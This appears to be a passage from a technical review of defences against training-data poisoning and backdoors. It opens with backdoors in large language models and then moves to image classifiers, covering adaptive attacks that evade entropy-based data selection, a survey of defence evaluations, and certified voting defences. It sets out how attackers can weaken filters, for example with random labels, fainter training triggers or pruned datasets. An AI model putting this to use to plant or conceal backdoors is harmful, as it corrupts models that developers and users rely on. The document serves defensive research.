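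At this scale, a detector can be useful for excluding poisoned documents but too imprecise to pick them out reliably. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), and poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were about as long, there would be roughly 155 million of them. A detector with 闫 and 尤's false-alarm rate of 0.06% would flag about 93,000 clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones, so its precision would be below 0.3%. Discarding every flagged document would barely shrink the training set, but anyone looking for the attacker's documents would have to read hundreds of clean ones for each poisoned one.

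The number of poisoned samples needed can rise with model size rather than stay constant. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) tested a more complicated backdoor on three sizes of the LLaMA model. The 7-billion-parameter version needed a poisoning rate of 3%, the 13-billion version at least 5%, and the 30-billion version at least 10%. All three were trained on the same dataset, so the higher rates meant more poisoned samples.

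The success of a poisoning attack can depend as much on which poisoned samples are used as on how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned samples fixed, and attack success still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which samples they used. Two filters that miss the same number of poisoned samples can therefore leave backdoors of very different strength, even though their recall is the same.

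## Attackers who know the selection rule

Most attackers in the experiments so far ignored how the developer would select data. An adaptive attacker knows the selection rule and designs the poison with it in mind. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), finding backdoored samples isn't a well-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. Every defence therefore relies on such assumptions, and an attacker who knows them can try to violate them.

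### What the attacker knows and which assumptions can fail

Zhao and Wressnegger let the attacker change samples in the training set but not the training process. In their adaptive tests, the attacker also has the whole dataset, knows that the developer will select samples by cumulative entropy, and can train networks to compute the same scores. Someone who contributes a few thousand images to a large collection would usually know less, although a similar public dataset might be a good enough substitute for the full one.

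Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, assume the attacker knows even more, including the test data and the defender's training procedure. They accept that real attackers may not know all of this, but want defences to hold up even if they do.

The methods in the earlier sections rely on four main assumptions:

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | What breaks it |
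|---|---|---|
| Poison is easy to learn | Cumulative entropy, anti-backdoor learning | Poison that the network learns slowly |
| Poison is isolated | EPIC, outlier filters | Poisoned samples that resemble one another |
| Poison is consistently labelled | Cumulative entropy, confusion training | Triggered samples with a mixture of labels |
| Poison is redundant, and so are the clean images discarded with it | Cumulative entropy | A dataset with few redundant clean images |

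Some selection rules are hard to evade at the same time. Poisoned samples that resemble one another pass an isolation test, but a network tends to learn them quickly, which makes them easier to catch by entropy. A developer might benefit from combining the two kinds of rule, though tests of such combinations seem to be lacking.

### Poison that is harder to learn

In one test, Zhao and Wressnegger put the triggers on images that were already hard to learn. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and measured attack success with and without their defence. IAB and ISSBA, two of the attacks in the table, give each image its own trigger.

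| Attack | Harder poison, no defence | Ordinary poison, with defence | Harder poison, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Blend | 92.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| IAB | 99.6% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| WaNet | 79.1% | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| ISSBA | 98.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Low Frequency | 92.6% | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive Blend | 100.0% | 5.7% | 11.7% |

The defence still removed most of every backdoor's effect, but average attack success rose from 2.0% to 4.9%. WaNet's success rate rose the most in relative terms, probably because networks already learn it slowly. In some cases the defence also reduced accuracy by more than usual, up to 1.7 points for WaNet.

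A more elaborate attacker, who searched repeatedly for poisoned samples with high cumulative entropy, did no better. After ten rounds of searching, the WaNet attack succeeded 96.3% of the time without the defence and 2.4% with it. Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that the search doesn't make poisoned samples nearly as uncertain as informative clean ones.

### Poison with inconsistent labels

Random labels were more effective, and BadNets, the example in the previous section, was not the worst case. The columns give the share of poisoned samples with a random label, and each cell shows attack success without and then with the defence:

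| Attack | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.3% → 3.4% | 92.0% → 6.6% | 73.2% → 16.6% |
| Blend | 95.0% → 2.4% | 85.1% → 3.9% | 64.7% → 9.7% |
| IAB | 98.8% → 5.7% | 89.5% → 9.8% | 71.3% → 30.0% |
| WaNet | 90.5% → 3.3% | 80.9% → 3.4% | 78.6% → 8.7% |
| ISSBA | 94.1% → 1.4% | 89.4% → 3.7% | 65.9% → 18.7% |
| Low Frequency | 97.0% → 8.9% | 88.0% → 11.5% | 71.4% → 24.0% |
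| Adaptive Blend | 65.6% → 13.9% | 34.4% → 15.9% | 33.1% → 15.7% |

In the worst case, IAB with half random labels, the attack succeeded 30.0% of the time despite the defence. That might be enough for an attacker who can try several triggered inputs and needs only one to work. The random labels also weakened the attacks. Without a defence, IAB's success fell from nearly 100% to 71.3%, and Adaptive Blend's fell to about a third.

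Inconsistent triggers helped the attacker much less than inconsistent labels. When the attacker chose randomly among four triggers, the defence still kept attack success between 0.5% and 2.1% for all four. All the triggers led to the same class, so the network could learn each as a separate shortcut.

Zhao and Wressnegger also took all the poisoned images from a single class, with an overall poisoning rate of 1%. They repeated this for every class except the target, and attack success averaged below 5%.

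### A dataset with little to spare

An attacker who publishes an entire dataset could remove its redundant images in advance. The developer would then have to choose between keeping poison and losing useful data. Zhao and Wressnegger simulated this by reducing CIFAR-10 to an informative half before poisoning it.

The defence kept about 76% of the smaller dataset, compared with about 55% of the full one. Accuracy was 1.2–1.9 points lower than without the defence. Attack success was at most 1.3% for BadNets, Blend and IAB, and 4.4% for WaNet.

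Under the WaNet attack, 1.38% of the coreset was poisoned, compared with 0.20% in the ordinary test. Assuming the attacker poisoned the usual 5% of the images, the enrichment factor rose from 0.04 to 0.28. That is still a large reduction, but the coreset was less clean when the defence had fewer spare images to discard.

### Does evasion make an attack weaker?

The results with random labels suggest a reassuring argument, which is that an attacker can get past the defence only by weakening the backdoor. It has three premises:

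1. To survive selection, a poisoned sample has to keep the network uncertain over many epochs.
2. The network stays uncertain only if it hasn't learnt the trigger well.
3. A trigger that the network hasn't learnt well doesn't work reliably on new inputs.

The first premise follows from the selection rule, but the attack can work even if selection removes some of the attacker's samples. Adaptive Blend succeeded 5.7% of the time with about 150 of its images left.

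The second premise wrongly equates slow learning with weak learning. The defence measures entropy during the first 50 epochs, but the final network trains for 200, so a trigger that the network learns late can have a high cumulative entropy and still work almost every time in the end. The tests with harder poison show that an attack can get better at evading the defence while losing almost no strength. Adaptive Blend still succeeded almost every time without a defence, and its success rate against the defence doubled. IAB's success rate against the defence tripled, also with hardly any loss of strength, though its results varied a lot between runs.

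The third premise fails if the attacker uses a stronger trigger on new inputs than in the training data. Adaptive Blend puts a partial, fainter trigger in the training images and uses the complete, clearer one only after training. The network may be unsure about the training images and still respond strongly to the complete trigger.

In principle, random labels don't have to weaken a backdoor either. If half the triggered images have the target label and the rest have labels drawn evenly from all ten classes, 55% end up with the target label and 5% with each of the others. A classifier that learnt these proportions would still choose the target class for every triggered input. Real networks chose it much less often, perhaps because they memorised some of the individual labels, but the drop came from how they trained rather than from a mathematical limit on the attack.

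An attacker who expects the defence cares about success against that defence, even where evading it weakens the attack otherwise. Going from no random labels to half random labels lowered IAB's undefended success by about 29 points but raised its success against the defence by about the same amount. That change benefits an attacker who is confident that the developer will use the defence.

The worst case may also lie outside the tested range. IAB's success against the defence was still rising when half the labels were random. It has to fall before all the labels are random, because completely random labels wouldn't link the trigger to any class, but the tests don't show where the decline begins.

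The trade-off has therefore been observed in some measurements but not proved. The measurements used one network on CIFAR-10, and the people who designed the defence also designed the attacks on it, mostly changing one property of the poison at a time. An outsider trying to break the defence might combine several changes or optimise the poison directly for success after selection.

### How earlier defences fared

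Koh and colleagues found a similar problem with data sanitisation, which filters out anomalous examples before training. Using coordinated poisoned examples that made up just 3% of the data, they raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24% despite sanitisation. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that many existing attacks leave poisoned and clean samples in separate groups in a network's features, but that an attacker can suppress this separation and defeat the defences that depend on it.

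Adaptive Blend, an attack from that work, also defeats defences that don't look for separate groups of features. In Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 96% of the time against V&B.

The attack also succeeded 75% of the time against Harvey, the researchers' own earlier defence, and 97% of the time on GTSRB. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* had also tested Harvey with an adaptive attack. An adaptive test by a defence's designers is therefore useful, but it can't show that other attacks will fail.

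More recent detectors face the same problem. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks can defeat state-of-the-art detectors by making poisoned samples hard to tell from clean ones. Its own detector's precision stayed above 90% against such attacks, including new ones designed for the study, but this result again comes from the people who built the detector.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. More than 73% evaluated their defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used the full ImageNet benchmark.

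They then ran 15 defences themselves, including several that select or filter training data, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The results depended heavily on the dataset. On ImageNet, Meta-Sift, which looks for a small clean subset, reduced attack success to below 1% with accuracy of about 71%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was only about 12%, and at a 5% poisoning rate the attacks still succeeded 48% of the time on average.

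Results also changed with the poisoning rate, but a higher rate did not always make attacks more successful. With CBD as the defence, attacks on CIFAR-100 succeeded 46% of the time when 1% of the data was poisoned and 13% of the time when 5% was. Across ten runs of one BadNets test, attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, which they say probably underestimates some of them. They also ran the same five attacks against all the defences instead of designing a new one for each. They did not test cumulative entropy, and no independent group seems to have published an adaptive attack on it.

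### Voting instead of recognising poison

A different kind of defence doesn't need to recognise poison at all. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how much influence any one training example can have, whatever it looks like:

1. Divide the training set into $k$ separate parts. Assign each example to a part by a fixed rule that depends only on that example, such as the sum of its pixel values.
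2. Train one network on each part, with fixed random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same network.
3. Let all $k$ networks classify a new input, and choose the class with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, so it can change at most one vote. If $n_1$ networks vote for the winning class and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the result is safe from up to about

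$$\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

added or removed examples. The division by two is necessary because a vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the gap by two.

Suppose 250 networks cast 180 votes for "bird", 40 for "aeroplane" and 30 for other classes. An attacker would need to poison about 70 parts to change the result, because this could at most turn 70 bird votes into aeroplane votes, for a tie at 110 each. Altering an existing image counts as removing one example and adding another, which can affect two parts, so 35 altered images might be enough.

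Knowing the rule doesn't help the attacker get around this limit. The attacker can choose which part each poisoned image goes into, but the guarantee already covers the worst choice. The guarantee also holds whether the poison is easy, hard, isolated or clustered.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee applies to backdoors as well as to targeted poisoning, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool networks trained on clean data. The vote on a triggered image is then the same as it would have been without the poison.

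The main drawback is that each network sees only a small part of the data. In the following results, the median guarantee is the number of added or removed examples at which half the test images are still certain to be classified correctly:

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
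| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A single ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 reaches about 94–95%. Levine and Feizi used an older network, which explains part of the difference, but voting still clearly lowers accuracy a lot. More parts should allow larger guarantees, and on MNIST they did. On CIFAR-10, the networks became so inaccurate that the votes were too close to allow this. With 250 parts, an average of only about 88 networks voted for the right class, so a result like 180 to 40 would be unusual.

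Each altered image counts as two changes, so a median guarantee of nine changes covers four altered images. That is enough for the smallest targeted attacks, in which one poisoned image can be sufficient, but far too few for the backdoor tests with 2,500 poisoned images, which count as 5,000 changes. The guarantee from $k$ networks can cover at most $k/2$ changes, so a developer would need to split the training data into at least 10,000 parts. Each part would then hold five CIFAR-10 images, fewer than one per class. An attack that exceeds the guaranteed number may still fail, but the guarantee no longer rules out its success.

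Accuracy falls much less if the developer can trust the images and worries only about changed labels. In a second version of the method, all the networks share features learnt from the full set of images without labels, and each uses only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% and the median guarantee was 392 changed labels, about 0.8% of the dataset. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who also adds a trigger to the images.

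*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by letting each example contribute to several networks in a controlled way. Like the original method, it has to run many networks on every new input, so prediction takes more computation even when training doesn't.

Voting can be combined with coreset selection, but the data must be divided before selection to preserve the guarantee. If a developer scores the whole dataset first and then divides up the coreset, one poisoned example can change the scoring network and so affect which images are chosen for every part. Selecting within each part preserves the guarantee as long as the selection is deterministic and uses no data from the other parts, but the rule then has only a small amount of data from which to learn what is easy or hard.
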